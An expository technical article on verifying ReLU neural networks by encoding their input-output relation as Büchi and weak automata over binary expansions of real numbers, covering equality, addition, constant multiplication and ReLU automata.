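# Neural networks as automata: encoding input-output behaviour as a formal language and verifying it

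## Feedforward networks, infinite words and Büchi automata

A neural network is a function built from many small arithmetic units, with numerical parameters learned in training. Neural network verification tries to prove that a mathematical statement about this function holds for every input in some region, or to find a counterexample. Most tools pass the problem to a constraint solver or an optimiser. A less common approach turns it into a problem about formal languages. It writes inputs and outputs as infinite strings of digits and builds a finite automaton that accepts exactly those strings in which the output digits encode the network's output for the given input. We can then use standard operations on automata to answer questions about the network. *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) gives this construction, and Bollig's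 lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Université Paris-Saclay, 2026) adopt much of it.

### ReLU networks and the relation they compute

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each layer has an n-by-m matrix A of weights, a vector b of n biases and an activation function f. It takes a vector x of m real numbers and returns the vector f(A·x + b) of n real numbers. Each row of A belongs to one node, which computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, adds its own bias and applies f. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the network computes the composition of the layer functions. In a ReLU network, f is either the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), or the identity, which mostly appears in the last layer. Convolutional networks, in which a node is connected to only part of the previous layer, fit the same definition if the missing connections get weight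 zero.

One of Bollig's example networks computes the maximum of two numbers. Its first layer has three ReLU nodes with outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂). Its second layer has a single identity node, which adds the first two outputs and subtracts the third. Since max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) = x₂, the result is max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which equals max(x₁, x₂). On the input (2, −4), the three ReLU nodes produce 6, 0 and 4, and the network outputs 6 + 0 − 4 = 2.

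The input-output relation of a network is the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is the network's output on x. For the maximum network, it contains ((2, −4), 2) but not ((2, −4), 3). The relation holds the same information as the function, but it suits automata better because an automaton only accepts or rejects, and the relation treats inputs and outputs alike, as a list of m + n numbers that either belongs to the relation or does not.

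Both Bollig and Sälzer and colleagues require rational weights and biases. An algorithm that turns a network into an automaton has to read the network first, and an arbitrary real number has no finite description, whereas a rational number is a pair of integers. In practice this costs little, since every floating-point weight is already rational. The inputs are under no such restriction and range over all real numbers. (The relation does describe exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds as it goes, so the mathematical network and the running program can differ slightly.)

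The basic verification question is whether some input in a given region produces an output with an unwanted property. Testing can find such an input but cannot prove that none exists. A second network in Bollig's notes shows how misleading a few tests can be. It has the same shape as the maximum network but less tidy weights, such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It outputs 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), each within 0.25 of the maximum. But on (0, 1000) it outputs 997.27, and the error keeps growing as the second input grows.

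Robustness is the best-known special case. The region consists of all inputs within a small distance of a reference input, such as a photograph of a traffic sign, and the unwanted property is a change of class. The classifier is robust around that photograph if it assigns every input in the region the same class as the photograph.

### Infinite words and Büchi automata

An infinite word is an endless sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as 010101… over the alphabet {0, 1}. Infinite words are relevant here because they can represent real numbers. For example, 010101… gives the digits of 1/3 after the binary point.

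An ordinary finite automaton reads a finite word symbol by symbol, moves between finitely many states, and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. An infinite word has no end, so it needs a different acceptance condition. A Büchi automaton also has a finite set of states, an initial state, transitions labelled with symbols, and a set of accepting states, but a run on an infinite word is accepting if it visits accepting states infinitely often. In Bollig's two-state example, every 1 leads to the accepting state and every 0 leads to the other state. The automaton accepts 010101… because the run reaches the accepting state at every second step, and it rejects 111000… because the run reaches that state three times and never again. It recognises the set of words with infinitely many 1s. A set of infinite words is an omega-regular language if some Büchi automaton recognises it.

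Büchi automata may be nondeterministic, meaning that a state may have several transitions for the same symbol. The automaton accepts a word if at least one of its runs on that word is accepting. On finite words, nondeterminism can save states but doesn't let automata recognise more languages, but *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz, 2022) recalls that nondeterministic Büchi automata recognise strictly more languages of infinite words than deterministic ones.

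The standard example is the set of words with only finitely many 1s, for which Wilke (2016), in *ω-Automata*, draws a two-state nondeterministic automaton. The states are called W (wait) and Z (zeros only) here. W is not accepting, and the automaton can stay there on any symbol. On a 0 it can also move to Z, which is accepting and has a transition only for 0, back to itself. Moving to Z amounts to guessing that the last 1 has passed, and if the guess is wrong, the run stops at the next 1.

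No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the infinite binary words with finitely many 1s. If one did, it would accept 000…, so it would reach an accepting state after some finite number of zeros. If we insert a 1 there and continue with zeros, the new word still has finitely many 1s, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again after the 1. Repeating this forever yields a word with infinitely many 1s whose only run visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts a word it should reject.

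### Combining automata and testing for emptiness

An automaton reads several numbers at once by using tuples as symbols. For the maximum network, each symbol is a column of three entries, one each for x₁, x₂ and the output. Each row of the resulting word is called a track and encodes one number. The method needs only a few operations on such automata.

An automaton for the union of two languages combines their automata by adding a new initial state that can branch into either. An automaton for the intersection runs both in parallel. Its states are pairs, with one state from each automaton, so the sizes multiply. In the general Büchi case, the pairs need an extra marker because the two automata may visit their accepting states at different moments, and the product must ensure that both do so infinitely often.

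Projection deletes a track. Bollig's construction keeps the same states and transitions but removes one entry from each label. The new automaton accepts a word if some choice of digits for the deleted track would have made the old one accept, so deleting a track means "there exists a value for this number". Projection thus removes the intermediate values inside a network from the final automaton. It can also make a deterministic automaton nondeterministic, because two transitions from the same state labelled (0, 0) and (0, 1) are both labelled 0 once the second track is gone.

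The remaining operation is the emptiness check, which decides whether an automaton accepts no word. The language is nonempty exactly if some accepting state is reachable from the initial state and lies on a cycle. An accepting run visits accepting states infinitely often, and there are only finitely many of them, so it must return to at least one. Conversely, a run that reaches such a state and then repeats the cycle forever is accepting. To find such a state, one depth-first pass sorts the reachable states into strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of states in which every state can reach every other. The language is nonempty exactly if one of these components contains an accepting state and at least one transition that stays inside it. The search handles each state and each transition a bounded number of times, so its running time is linear in their total number. If the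 language is nonempty, the path to the accepting state and the cycle through it give a word that the automaton accepts.

Time linear in the size of the automaton can still be exponential in the size of the network, because the automaton can be exponentially larger than the network. The alphabet also grows exponentially, since k tracks of binary digits give 2^k columns, and two states can have a separate transition for each column. Sälzer and colleagues note that n states form at most n² ordered pairs, so an implementation should store the columns for each pair symbolically instead of listing them.

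### Weak automata

A Büchi automaton is weak if the states in each strongly connected component are either all accepting or all non-accepting. The automaton with states W and Z is weak, since each state is a component by itself. The automaton for infinitely many 1s is not weak, because its two states can reach each other and only one of them is accepting. In a weak automaton, a run eventually stays in one component, so it visits accepting states infinitely often exactly when it visits non-accepting states only finitely often. A co-Büchi automaton accepts a word if some run visits a designated set of bad states only finitely often. A weak automaton is therefore both a Büchi automaton and a co-Büchi automaton, with the non-accepting states as the bad states.

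For networks, Sälzer and colleagues need only "eventually-always" automata, which are even more restricted. Once a run of such an automaton moves from non-accepting to accepting states, it can never go back. W and Z form an automaton of this kind.

Weak automata recognise fewer languages than general Büchi automata. For example, no weak automaton, deterministic or not, recognises the set of words with infinitely many 1s. Suppose one with n states did, and take the word that endlessly repeats n zeros followed by a 1. An accepting run on this word eventually stays inside an accepting component. While it reads a block of n zeros there, it passes through a sequence of n + 1 states, so some state occurs twice and the component contains a cycle that reads only zeros. A run that enters this cycle and stays in it forever is also accepting, so the automaton accepts a word with only finitely many 1s,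 which contradicts the assumption.

It follows that nondeterministic weak automata are not closed under complement, since W and Z recognise the complementary language. Exchanging accepting and non-accepting states does not produce the complement here, because W becomes accepting and every word has a run that stays in W, so the automaton accepts every word. The exchange works only for deterministic weak automata, where each word has a single run.

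Making a weak automaton deterministic is therefore worth some effort, and it is easier than for Büchi automata in general. On finite words, the usual method is the subset construction, which tracks the set of all states the automaton could be in. This set is not enough for Büchi acceptance, which requires a single run to visit accepting states infinitely often. On 010101…, the set contains the accepting state Z after every 0, but each run that enters Z ends one symbol later.

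Under the co-Büchi view, a word is accepted if some run eventually avoids the bad states. The "breakpoint" construction checks this with two sets. *An Effective Decision Procedure for Linear Arithmetic over the Integers and Reals* (Boigelot, Jodogne and Wolper, 2005) applied it to automata that read real numbers. The first set, S, is the usual subset. The second, R, holds the states at the end of runs that have stayed in accepting states since the last reset. A breakpoint occurs whenever R becomes empty, and the next step refills R with all accepting states in the new S. The word is in the language exactly if breakpoints occur only finitely often. For W and Z, the construction yields two states. After a 0, S is {W, Z} and R is {Z}; after a 1, S is {W} and R is empty. The new automaton is deterministic, and because every 1 causes a breakpoint, it accepts the words with finitely many 1s. If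 we require infinitely many breakpoints instead, the same graph recognises the complement and is identical to Bollig's two-state automaton except for the initial state.

Each original state is outside S, in S alone, or in both sets, so n states give at most 3^n pairs. Boigelot and colleagues give a worst case of 2^O(n), which is the same order as for finite words and lower than the 2^O(n log n) for general Büchi automata.

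The example shows that the breakpoint construction does not always produce a weak automaton. But Boigelot and colleagues proved that one can always relabel the result as a weak automaton when the set is definable in linear arithmetic. If a component of a deterministic automaton has both an accepting and a rejecting cycle, one can build an infinite sequence of words that are alternately inside and outside the language, each differing from the previous one only in later and later digits. This is impossible for solution sets of linear constraints, with or without their boundaries, and the relation of a ReLU network is such a set.

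Deterministic weak automata are also easier to minimise than deterministic Büchi automata in general, for which minimisation is NP-complete. Each deterministic weak automaton has a unique smallest equivalent, which an algorithm by Christof Löding finds in time O(n log n). The algorithm first adjusts whether components without cycles are accepting. This does not change the language, because no run can remain in those components. It then applies the standard minimisation method for finite words. Because the smallest automaton is unique, one can check whether two sets are equal by comparing the graphs of their smallest automata.

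In experiments on periodic sets in three dimensions, Boigelot and colleagues also found that projecting out a variable and making the result deterministic always reduced the number of states, although in theory the number could have grown exponentially. This is encouraging for arithmetic, but these automata had only three tracks, far fewer than a network with hundreds of inputs would need.

### From arithmetic to neural networks

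The idea of deciding arithmetic with automata goes back to the early 1960s, when the logician J. Richard Büchi observed that finite automata can decide Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the integers with addition and order, if integers are written as strings of digits. An automaton can check an addition digit by digit, and closure operations on automata implement "and", "or", "not" and "there exists". The method remained mainly theoretical until the 1990s, when it was put to practical use for integers. In 1997 and 1998, Bernard Boigelot, Pierre Wolper and colleagues at Liège extended the representation to real numbers, using Büchi automata to read an infinite fractional part. They later showed that weak automata suffice, which mattered because the algorithms for general Büchi automata were too intricate to implement well. They used this result in LASH, a software package for infinite sets.

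In 2022, Sälzer and colleagues applied this approach to neural networks. They note that one could translate a ReLU network into a formula of linear real arithmetic and use the existing decision procedure. They build the automaton directly instead, because describing a network requires only a small part of that logic, without negation or universal quantifiers. They describe the result as conceptual and not yet practical.

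Automata have been used for longer with recurrent networks, which process a sequence of data points one after another. Researchers extract finite automata from trained recurrent networks to describe how they respond to sequences, with each symbol standing for a whole data point. Since data points are usually vectors of real numbers, the extraction first divides the input space into finitely many regions and gives each region a symbol, which loses any distinction between points in the same region. In the construction for feedforward networks, a symbol is a column of digits, and the entire infinite word describes one input together with its output. Each further symbol specifies the same values more precisely, and the full word represents them exactly. Encoding the inputs does not by itself guarantee this exactness. Sälzer and colleagues cite a method by Xu and colleagues that learns automata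 over a classifier's encoded inputs, but it relies on abstraction, and its automata only approximate the network.

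## Writing vectors of real numbers as infinite words

The encoding behind the construction is ordinary binary notation. Sälzer and colleagues and Bollig both use the alphabet {+, −, 0, 1, .} and write a real number as a sign, finitely many integer digits, a point and infinitely many fractional digits. The word

s aₙ₋₁ … a₁ a₀ . b₁ b₂ b₃ …

encodes the number

± (aₙ₋₁·2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + a₁·2 + a₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + b₃/8 + …),

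where the symbol s decides between plus and minus. The fractional part is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the sum always converges and each word has exactly one value. For example, +110.1000… encodes 6.5. The integer part may be empty, so +.1000… encodes 1/2.

Negative numbers can also be written without a separate sign. In *An Effective Decision Procedure for Linear Arithmetic with Integer and Real Variables*, a preprint of their 2005 paper, Boigelot, Jodogne and Wolper write them in r's complement, where the base r can be any integer from 2 upwards. In base 2, the first digit counts negatively, so the word 10010.1000… stands for −16 + 2 + 0.5 = −13.5. Repeating the first digit lengthens the word without changing the number, so 110010.1000… is −32 + 16 + 2 + 0.5 = −13.5. With this notation, an automaton for addition doesn't have to treat each combination of signs separately. The construction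 for networks keeps the separate sign and handles the extra cases.

### The order of the digits

The digits are written most significant first, because an infinite fraction has no last digit to start from. For integers alone, the opposite order is more convenient. An automaton can then add as people do by hand, starting with the last digit and passing carries to the left, so it only has to store the current carry. An automaton that adds real numbers has to read from the left, so it must handle carries before it has read the digits that cause them.

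The two orders also differ in what a finite piece of the word determines. The last three binary digits of a natural number fix its remainder on division by 8 but do not limit how large it is. When the most significant digit comes first, each digit after the point halves the interval containing the number. After +0.10, for instance, the number lies between 0.5 (0.1000…) and 0.75 (0.10111…), inclusive. Words that agree on many fractional digits therefore encode numbers that are close together. The argument that weak automata suffice for linear constraints depends on this, because it involves comparing words that differ only in later and later digits.

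### Tracks and well-formed words

A vector gets one track for each component. Sälzer and colleagues give this example with two tracks:

```
first track:   −  0 1 1 0 1  .  1 0 0 0 0 …
second track:  +  1 0 1 0 0  .  1 0 1 0 1 …
```

The first track has the integer part 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 and the fractional part 1/2, so it encodes −13.5. The second has the integer part 16 + 4 = 20 and the fractional part 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, so it encodes 20⅔. An automaton reads the columns from left to right, starting with (−, +), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first track has a leading zero because 13 needs four binary digits and 20 needs five.

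The extra zero lines up the two points, so each column holds digits of the same place value. Without this alignment, one track could be arbitrarily many digits ahead of the other. To add or compare the two numbers, an automaton would then have to store all the digits in between, which is impossible with finitely many states.

A word over columns is well-formed if its first column contains only signs, exactly one later column consists of points, and all other columns contain only 0s and 1s. An automaton with three states can check this. It moves from the start state to the integer state on any column of signs. It stays in the integer state while it reads columns of binary digits, and moves to the fraction state when it reads the column of points. It then stays in the fraction state, the only accepting state, while it reads further columns of binary digits.

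There are no other transitions, so the run ends if only one track has its point in some column, or if a second column of points appears. If the word has no point, the run stays in the integer state forever and is not accepting. With two tracks, the automaton uses four columns of signs, four columns of digits and the column of points, out of 25 possible columns. Adding tracks adds columns but no states. Intersecting any other automaton with this one excludes ill-formed words, so from here on we assume all words are well-formed.

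Writing the entries of each column one after another avoids the large alphabet. Milchior (2017), in *A Quasi-Linear Time Algorithm Deciding Whether Weak Büchi Automata Reading Vectors of Reals …*, compares this "sequential" encoding with the "parallel" one above. The pair (8/3, 2/3), in binary 10.1010… and 00.1010…, becomes 1000.11001100…. For d non-negative numbers in binary, the sequential alphabet has three symbols, while the parallel one has 2^d + 1. Milchior notes that sequential encodings allow smaller automata, but that most papers use the parallel form because it simplifies notation and proofs.

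### Numbers with several encodings

Each word has one value, but each number has infinitely many words. The most obvious reason is that leading zeros change nothing, so +110.1000… and +0110.1000… both encode 6.5. Zero also has two signs, since +0.000… and −0.000… have the same value. (Complement notation has no sign, but there 1.111… is −1 + 1 and so also encodes zero.)

The remaining source of multiple encodings is the binary counterpart of 0.999… = 1. Because 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, we can replace an ending 1000… by 0111… without changing the value. The point may fall anywhere in the ending, so the number 12 is both +1100.000… and +1011.111…. *Implicit Real Vector Automata* (2010) calls such encodings dual and gives the example 1/4 = 0.01000… = 0.00111….

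As Boigelot and colleagues point out, the numbers with dual encodings are the rationals whose denominator has only prime factors that also divide the base. In base 10, both 11/2 and 1/5 have two expansions; those of 1/5 are 0.2000… and 0.1999…. In binary, 11/2 still has two, but 1/5 has only one, 0.00110011….

If we fix a large enough number of integer digits, each real number has one or two encodings. Zero has two because of its sign, nonzero numbers of the form m/2^p with m an integer also have two, and all other numbers have one. For a vector these counts multiply, so (0, 1/2, 1/3) has 2 · 2 · 1 = 4 encodings.

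To give each real number a unique notation, we would have to forbid one of the two endings. Forbidding words that end in 1s forever means requiring infinitely many 0s, which no weak automaton can check. The proof is the same as for infinitely many 1s, with the digits exchanged. Weak automata cannot forbid words that end in 0s forever either, since this means requiring infinitely many 1s. With a unique notation, we therefore could not use the simpler algorithms that weak automata allow.

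Boigelot and colleagues instead require that an automaton accept either all encodings of a vector or none. They call such an automaton a real vector automaton, and Milchior calls its language saturated. Without this requirement, the standard operations on automata would no longer match the operations on sets of numbers. Suppose one automaton accepts 1/2 only as 0.1000… and another accepts it only as 0.0111…. Both represent the set {1/2}, but the intersection of their languages is empty. The complement of the first automaton's language also contains 0.0111…, which encodes 1/2.

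Comparing smallest automata would also fail as a test of whether two sets are equal. Milchior gives a family of example languages, each formed by taking all encodings of non-negative numbers and removing some of those whose fractional part is a block of zeros followed by 1s forever. Every number keeps its other encoding, so these languages represent the same set even though they differ. Milchior's algorithm checks whether the smallest deterministic weak automaton for a language is saturated, in time almost linear in its size.

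### An automaton for equality

Accepting all encodings requires a way to tell when two tracks denote the same number but are written differently. Both tracks of a well-formed word have the same number of integer digits, so leading zeros cause no difficulty. The two signs of zero and the dual endings are the only remaining cases.

Suppose the signs agree and the tracks first differ at a place worth 2^i, where the first track has a 1 and the second a 0. All later places together are worth 2^(i−1) + 2^(i−2) + … = 2^i, which is just enough to make up the difference. The two tracks can therefore encode the same number only if all later digits are 0 in the first track and 1 in the second.

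The resulting automaton has nine states: a start state and two copies of each of four modes, one for the integer part and one for the fractional part. Reading the column of points moves the automaton from a mode's integer copy to its fractional copy. Only the fractional copies are accepting.

| Mode | How a run enters it | Columns that keep the run there |
|---|---|---|
| Same | (+, +) or (−, −) from the start state | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
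| First ahead | (1, 0) from Same | (0, 1) |
| Second ahead | (0, 1) from Same | (1, 0) |
| Both zero | (+, −) or (−, +) from the start state | (0, 0) |

Any other column ends the run. The equality automaton of Sälzer and colleagues has the same branches. Its main path handles identical tracks, two side branches handle the dual endings, and another handles zero with different signs.

If the first track holds +0.1000… and the second holds +0.0111…, the columns are (+, +), (0, 0), the column of points, (1, 0), and then (0, 1) forever. The signs lead to Same, and (0, 0) keeps the run there. The column of points leads to the accepting copy of Same, and (1, 0) leads to the accepting copy of First ahead. Every later column is (0, 1), so the run stays there and the automaton accepts. If we changed one of the 1s on the second track to 0, the run would meet (0, 0) in First ahead and stop, which is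 correct because the second number would then be smaller than 1/2.

First ahead also needs a copy for the integer part because the two tracks can differ before the point. For example, the two encodings of 12, +1100.000… and +1011.111…, differ from the second integer digit.

The automaton is deterministic, and no transition leads from an accepting state back to a non-accepting one, so it belongs to the eventually-always class. To compare two tracks out of many, we keep the nine states and allow any signs and digits on the other tracks. Bollig, Sälzer and colleagues use the equality automaton mainly as an auxiliary tool. For example, if an automaton for addition accepts only some encodings of a sum, the equality automaton can supply the others through an additional track.

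### Ultimately periodic words and rational numbers

An ultimately periodic word consists of a finite prefix followed by a finite block that repeats forever. The two-track example is ultimately periodic because the columns (0, 0) and (0, 1) alternate forever after the first fractional column.

If a track is ultimately periodic, its value is rational. Let its fractional part start with p digits that spell the integer U in binary and then repeat a block of q digits that spell V. By the formula for a geometric series, the fractional part equals

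U/2^p + V/(2^p · (2^q − 1)).

For .1010101…, we can take the prefix 1 and the block 01. Then p = 1, U = 1, q = 2 and V = 1, which gives 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The formula also covers dual endings such as .0111…, where the prefix 0 and the block 1 give 0 + 1/2 = 1/2.

Conversely, every rational number has an ultimately periodic encoding. We can find the binary digits of a fraction with denominator d by long division. Each step leaves one of the d remainders 0, …, d − 1, so some remainder must eventually recur, and the digits repeat from then on. For 2/3, the remainders alternate between 2 and 1, and the digits alternate between 1 and 0.

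If a Büchi automaton accepts any word, the emptiness check returns one that follows a path once and then repeats a cycle forever. Every non-empty omega-regular language therefore contains an ultimately periodic word. In a well-formed word the binary point occurs only once, so it must lie on the path, because the cycle would repeat it. Let p be the number of digits between the point and the start of the cycle, and q the length of the cycle. All tracks share the same p and q, so the word encodes a vector of rational numbers with common denominator 2^p · (2^q − 1).

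Suppose an automaton describes the real inputs on which a network misbehaves. If there are any, at least one is rational, and the check returns such an input exactly, as two finite lists of columns. This input may not be a floating-point number, because those have finite binary expansions and some rationals, such as 1/3, do not. One then has to round it before running the actual program, and the rounded input may no longer be a counterexample.

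Two omega-regular sets of vectors are equal if they contain the same rational vectors. If they differed, the vectors in one but not the other would form a non-empty omega-regular set, since Büchi automata are closed under intersection and complement, and this set would contain a rational vector. In particular, no Büchi automaton accepts exactly the encodings of √2, because none of those encodings is ultimately periodic. A node with all weights zero and bias √2 always outputs √2, so even this network would have no automaton if irrational biases were allowed.

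## Automata for addition, multiplication by a constant and ReLU

To build an automaton for a ReLU node, we need automata for addition, multiplication by a constant and ReLU, each of which should accept every encoding of every correct tuple of numbers. Sälzer and colleagues start with an addition automaton that keeps track of carries, and derive multiplication from it by adding and deleting tracks. Older work on automata for arithmetic has a more direct construction, in which each state stores one integer, the remainder. This construction gives much smaller automata for weighted sums and leads to a proof that multiplication by a constant cannot be done with substantially fewer states.

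### Addition with carries

Suppose an automaton checks whether x₁ + x₂ = y, where the tracks x₁, x₂ and y all have a plus sign. It reads each column before the digits that determine that column's incoming carry, so its state k records whether the next column must produce a carry (k = 1) or must not (k = 0). The leading column must not produce a carry, so k starts at 0.

Suppose the next column has the digits a₁, a₂ and b and receives the carry k′ from its right. The column adds up correctly if

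a₁ + a₂ + k′ = b + 2k.

The following column has to produce k′, so k′ is the next state. Solving the equation gives k′ = 2k + b − a₁ − a₂, and the automaton has a transition for the column only if this number is 0 or 1. The automaton can determine each carry before reading the digits that produce it because it also reads the output digit b.

| Current state k | Columns (a₁, a₂, b) that lead to k′ = 0 | Columns (a₁, a₂, b) that lead to k′ = 1 |
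|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) |

For 3 + 1 = 4, or 011 + 001 = 100 in binary, the columns are (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The state changes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, and returns to 0. As in the equality automaton, each state has one copy for the integer part and an accepting copy for the fractional part, so the automaton has four states.

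The same four states also handle the case where all three signs are minus, because reversing every sign leaves the equation between the absolute values unchanged. If the signs are (+, −, +), the equation is |x₁| − |x₂| = |y|, which is the same as |x₂| + |y| = |x₁|, so we can reuse the component with the tracks in a different order. Another reordering covers (+, −, −). Each component also covers the reversed signs, so three components of four states each and a start state are enough, which makes 13 states in total.

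This automaton misses some correct sums. Sälzer and colleagues give the example 4 + 4 = 8, with both fours ending in 1s forever:

```
x₁:  +  0 0 1 1 . 1 1 1 …
x₂:  +  0 0 1 1 . 1 1 1 …
y:   +  1 0 0 0 . 0 0 0 …
```

The first column of digits is (0, 0, 1), so the next column must produce a carry. But that column is (0, 0, 0), and its digits add up to at most 1 even with an incoming carry, so the run ends and the automaton rejects the word. The automaton accepts the same two fours if we write 8 as 0111.111…. The columns are then (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and an endless repetition of (1, 1, 1), and the state is always 1 from the second column on.

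The carry automaton accepts at least one encoding of the sum for every way of writing the two summands, provided there are enough leading zeros. Sälzer and colleagues therefore repair it with the equality automaton. They add a track z, use the carry automaton to check x₁ + x₂ = z and the equality automaton to check z = y, and then delete z. In the example, z can hold 0111.111… while y holds 1000.000…. The repair also covers the remaining sign combinations, such as (+, +, −), which are possible only if all three numbers are zero. In that case, z holds +0 and y holds −0.

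To add more than two numbers, we store the sum of all but the last number on an extra track, add the last number to it, and delete the track. Each additional number multiplies the number of states by at most a constant, so the resulting automaton for n numbers has at most 2^O(n) states.

### Multiplication and constants from addition

To check y = 2x, Sälzer and colleagues copy x to an extra track with the equality automaton, check that y is the sum of x and the copy, and then delete the copy.

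For a larger integer c, the construction uses the binary digits of c. If c = 5, which is 101 in binary, two extra tracks hold 2x and 4x, each obtained by doubling, and the addition automaton checks that y = x + 4x. The construction needs about log₂ c doublings and at most as many additions. Each of these automata has constant size, but intersecting them multiplies their sizes, so the result has 2^O(log c) states. This is polynomial in c but exponential in the number of bits of c. For a negative constant, the construction builds the automaton for its absolute value and swaps plus and minus on one track.

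Multiplication by a fraction c = n/q can be checked without division, because y = c·x holds exactly when n·x = q·y. One extra track holds n·x, another holds q·y, and the equality automaton compares them.

With fractions, deleting a track can make the automaton reject short encodings that it should accept. Let c = 2/3, x = 3 and y = 2. In binary, x and y are 11 and 10, which need only two integer digits, but the extra tracks hold 2·3 = 3·2 = 6, which needs three. After we delete those tracks, the automaton accepts +011.000… with +010.000… but rejects the shorter pair +11.000… with +10.000…. Boigelot and colleagues describe the same problem for projection in general. For example, if we remove the 8 from the vector (8, 1), the automaton no longer accepts the short encodings of 1.

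Bollig therefore follows every deletion with a closure step, which makes the automaton also accept each accepted word with leading columns of zeros removed. This step needs no new states. For each column of signs, it adds a direct transition from the start state to every state that the automaton can reach by reading that column and then any number of zero columns.

Sälzer and colleagues' formulas omit this step. Their emptiness checks still give the right answer, because the encodings with enough leading zeros remain and all automata in the construction accept additional leading zeros. But if we took a complement, the missing short encodings would count as solutions.

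An automaton can check directly that a track holds the constant 1, written as +1.000… or +.111…, possibly with leading zeros. For any other nonzero constant b, checking y = b is equivalent to checking (1/b)·y = 1.

### The ReLU automaton

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero, so its automaton only slightly modifies the nine-state equality automaton. The first track holds x and the second holds ReLU(x). As in the equality automaton, if the signs are (+, +), the two numbers must be equal, and if they are (+, −), both must be zero.

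If x has a minus sign, Sälzer and colleagues remove the old transitions and send the run to two new states, one for the integer part and one for the fractional part. These states allow any digits for x but only zeros on the second track, which can have either sign. For x = −13.5, the columns of digits are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0), then, after the point, (1, 0) and (0, 0) forever. The input −0.000… takes the same path and correctly gives zero.

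The automaton has eleven states regardless of the network. Like the equality automaton, it is deterministic and belongs to the eventually-always class. The remainder construction for multiplication needs far more states.

### Storing a remainder

*On the Construction of Automata from Linear Arithmetic Constraints* (Wolper and Boigelot) traces the idea for integer equations to Boudet and Comon (1996). *On the Expressiveness of Real and Integer Arithmetic Automata* (Boigelot, Rassart and Wolper, 1998) calls the representations of linear constraints over the reals "surprisingly compact". The clearest case for a network is y = c·x, where c is a positive integer and both signs are plus.

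Let X and Y be the integers spelled by the digits of x and y read so far, ignoring the point. The remainder is

d = c·X − Y.

It starts at 0. Reading a digit a of x and a digit b of y changes X to 2X + a and Y to 2Y + b, so the new remainder is

d′ = c·(2X + a) − (2Y + b) = 2d + c·a − b.

The automaton can therefore update d without storing X or Y. Reading the column of points leaves d unchanged.

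To keep the number of states finite, we need to know which remainders can still lead to a correct equation. Measured in units of the last place read, the unread digits of x add some number f to X, and those of y add some number g to Y. If the current place is the last before the point, or any later one, f and g lie between 0 and 1. Earlier in the integer part, the unread digits are also worth at most one unit of the last place read, so the same limits apply. The equation c·(X + f) = Y + g becomes

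d = g − c·f.

The right-hand side is at least −c and at most 1, so d must be one of the c + 2 integers −c, …, 0, 1. Each of these values is possible. If d ≤ 0, we can take f = −d/c and g = 0, and if d = 1, we can take f = 0 and g = 1.

Once d leaves this range, it can't return. If d ≥ 2, the next remainder is at least 2d − 1, which is larger than d. If d ≤ −c − 1, the next remainder is at most 2d + c, which is smaller than d. The automaton can therefore omit all transitions that leave the range.

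Conversely, if d stays in the range forever, then c·x = y. After n fractional digits, X/2ⁿ and Y/2ⁿ are x and y cut off after n places, and c·X/2ⁿ − Y/2ⁿ = d/2ⁿ. As n grows, the left-hand side tends to c·x − y and the right-hand side tends to 0 because d is bounded, so c·x − y = 0.

Let c = 3, x = 1/3 and y = 1. The only expansion of 1/3 is 0.010101…, but 1 has two. The live remainders are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, and the automaton passes through these:

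| Digits of y | After the integer digit | After 1 fractional digit | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000… | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 0.1111… | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, for instance, the second fractional column is (1, 0), which changes −2 to 2·(−2) + 3·1 − 0 = −1. Both sequences repeat forever, so the automaton accepts both words and needs no separate equality check. If we change the second fractional digit of 0.1111… to 0, the remainder after that digit is 1 instead of 0. The next column, (0, 1), leaves it at 1, and then (1, 1) would change it to 4, so the run ends. This is correct because y would now be 3/4.

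The remainders −c and 1 occur only with dual endings. If d = 1, x must continue with 0s forever and y with 1s forever. If d = −c, x must continue with 1s forever and y with 0s forever.

The same happens in addition. For x₁ + x₂ = y, the remainder is d = X₁ + X₂ − Y, the update is d′ = 2d + a₁ + a₂ − b, and the live range is −2 to 1. On the word for 4 + 4 = 8 that the carry automaton rejects, the columns (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) take the remainder to −1 and then −2. Every further column is (1, 1, 0), and since 2·(−2) + 1 + 1 − 0 = −2, the remainder stays at −2 and the remainder automaton accepts. Comparing the two update rules shows that the carry k is −d. The carry automaton is the remainder automaton without the states −2 and 1, which is why it misses some dual encodings.

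For c = 1, the remainders −1, 0 and 1 correspond to the modes Second ahead, Same and First ahead of the equality automaton. The automaton for y = c·x has 2c + 7 states (nine for c = 1): a start state, c + 2 remainder states before the point, c + 2 after it, and two states for zeros with opposite signs.

### A lower bound for multiplication

The number of states grows in proportion to c, and so exponentially in the number of bits of c. This growth is unavoidable, because every Büchi automaton for y = c·x, deterministic or not, has at least c + 2 states.

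We first show that every live remainder occurs. For d between −c and 1, let X = 1 and Y = c − d, which is never negative. Then c·X − Y = d, so writing X and Y with the same number of digits gives a finite word p_d that leads to d. Since d is live, p_d has an infinite continuation s_d that completes a correct equation.

The continuation determines the remainder that must come before it, because d = g − c·f. This also holds when the continuation begins in the integer part, since f and g can include the remaining integer digits as well as the fraction. So different remainders have disjoint sets of continuations.

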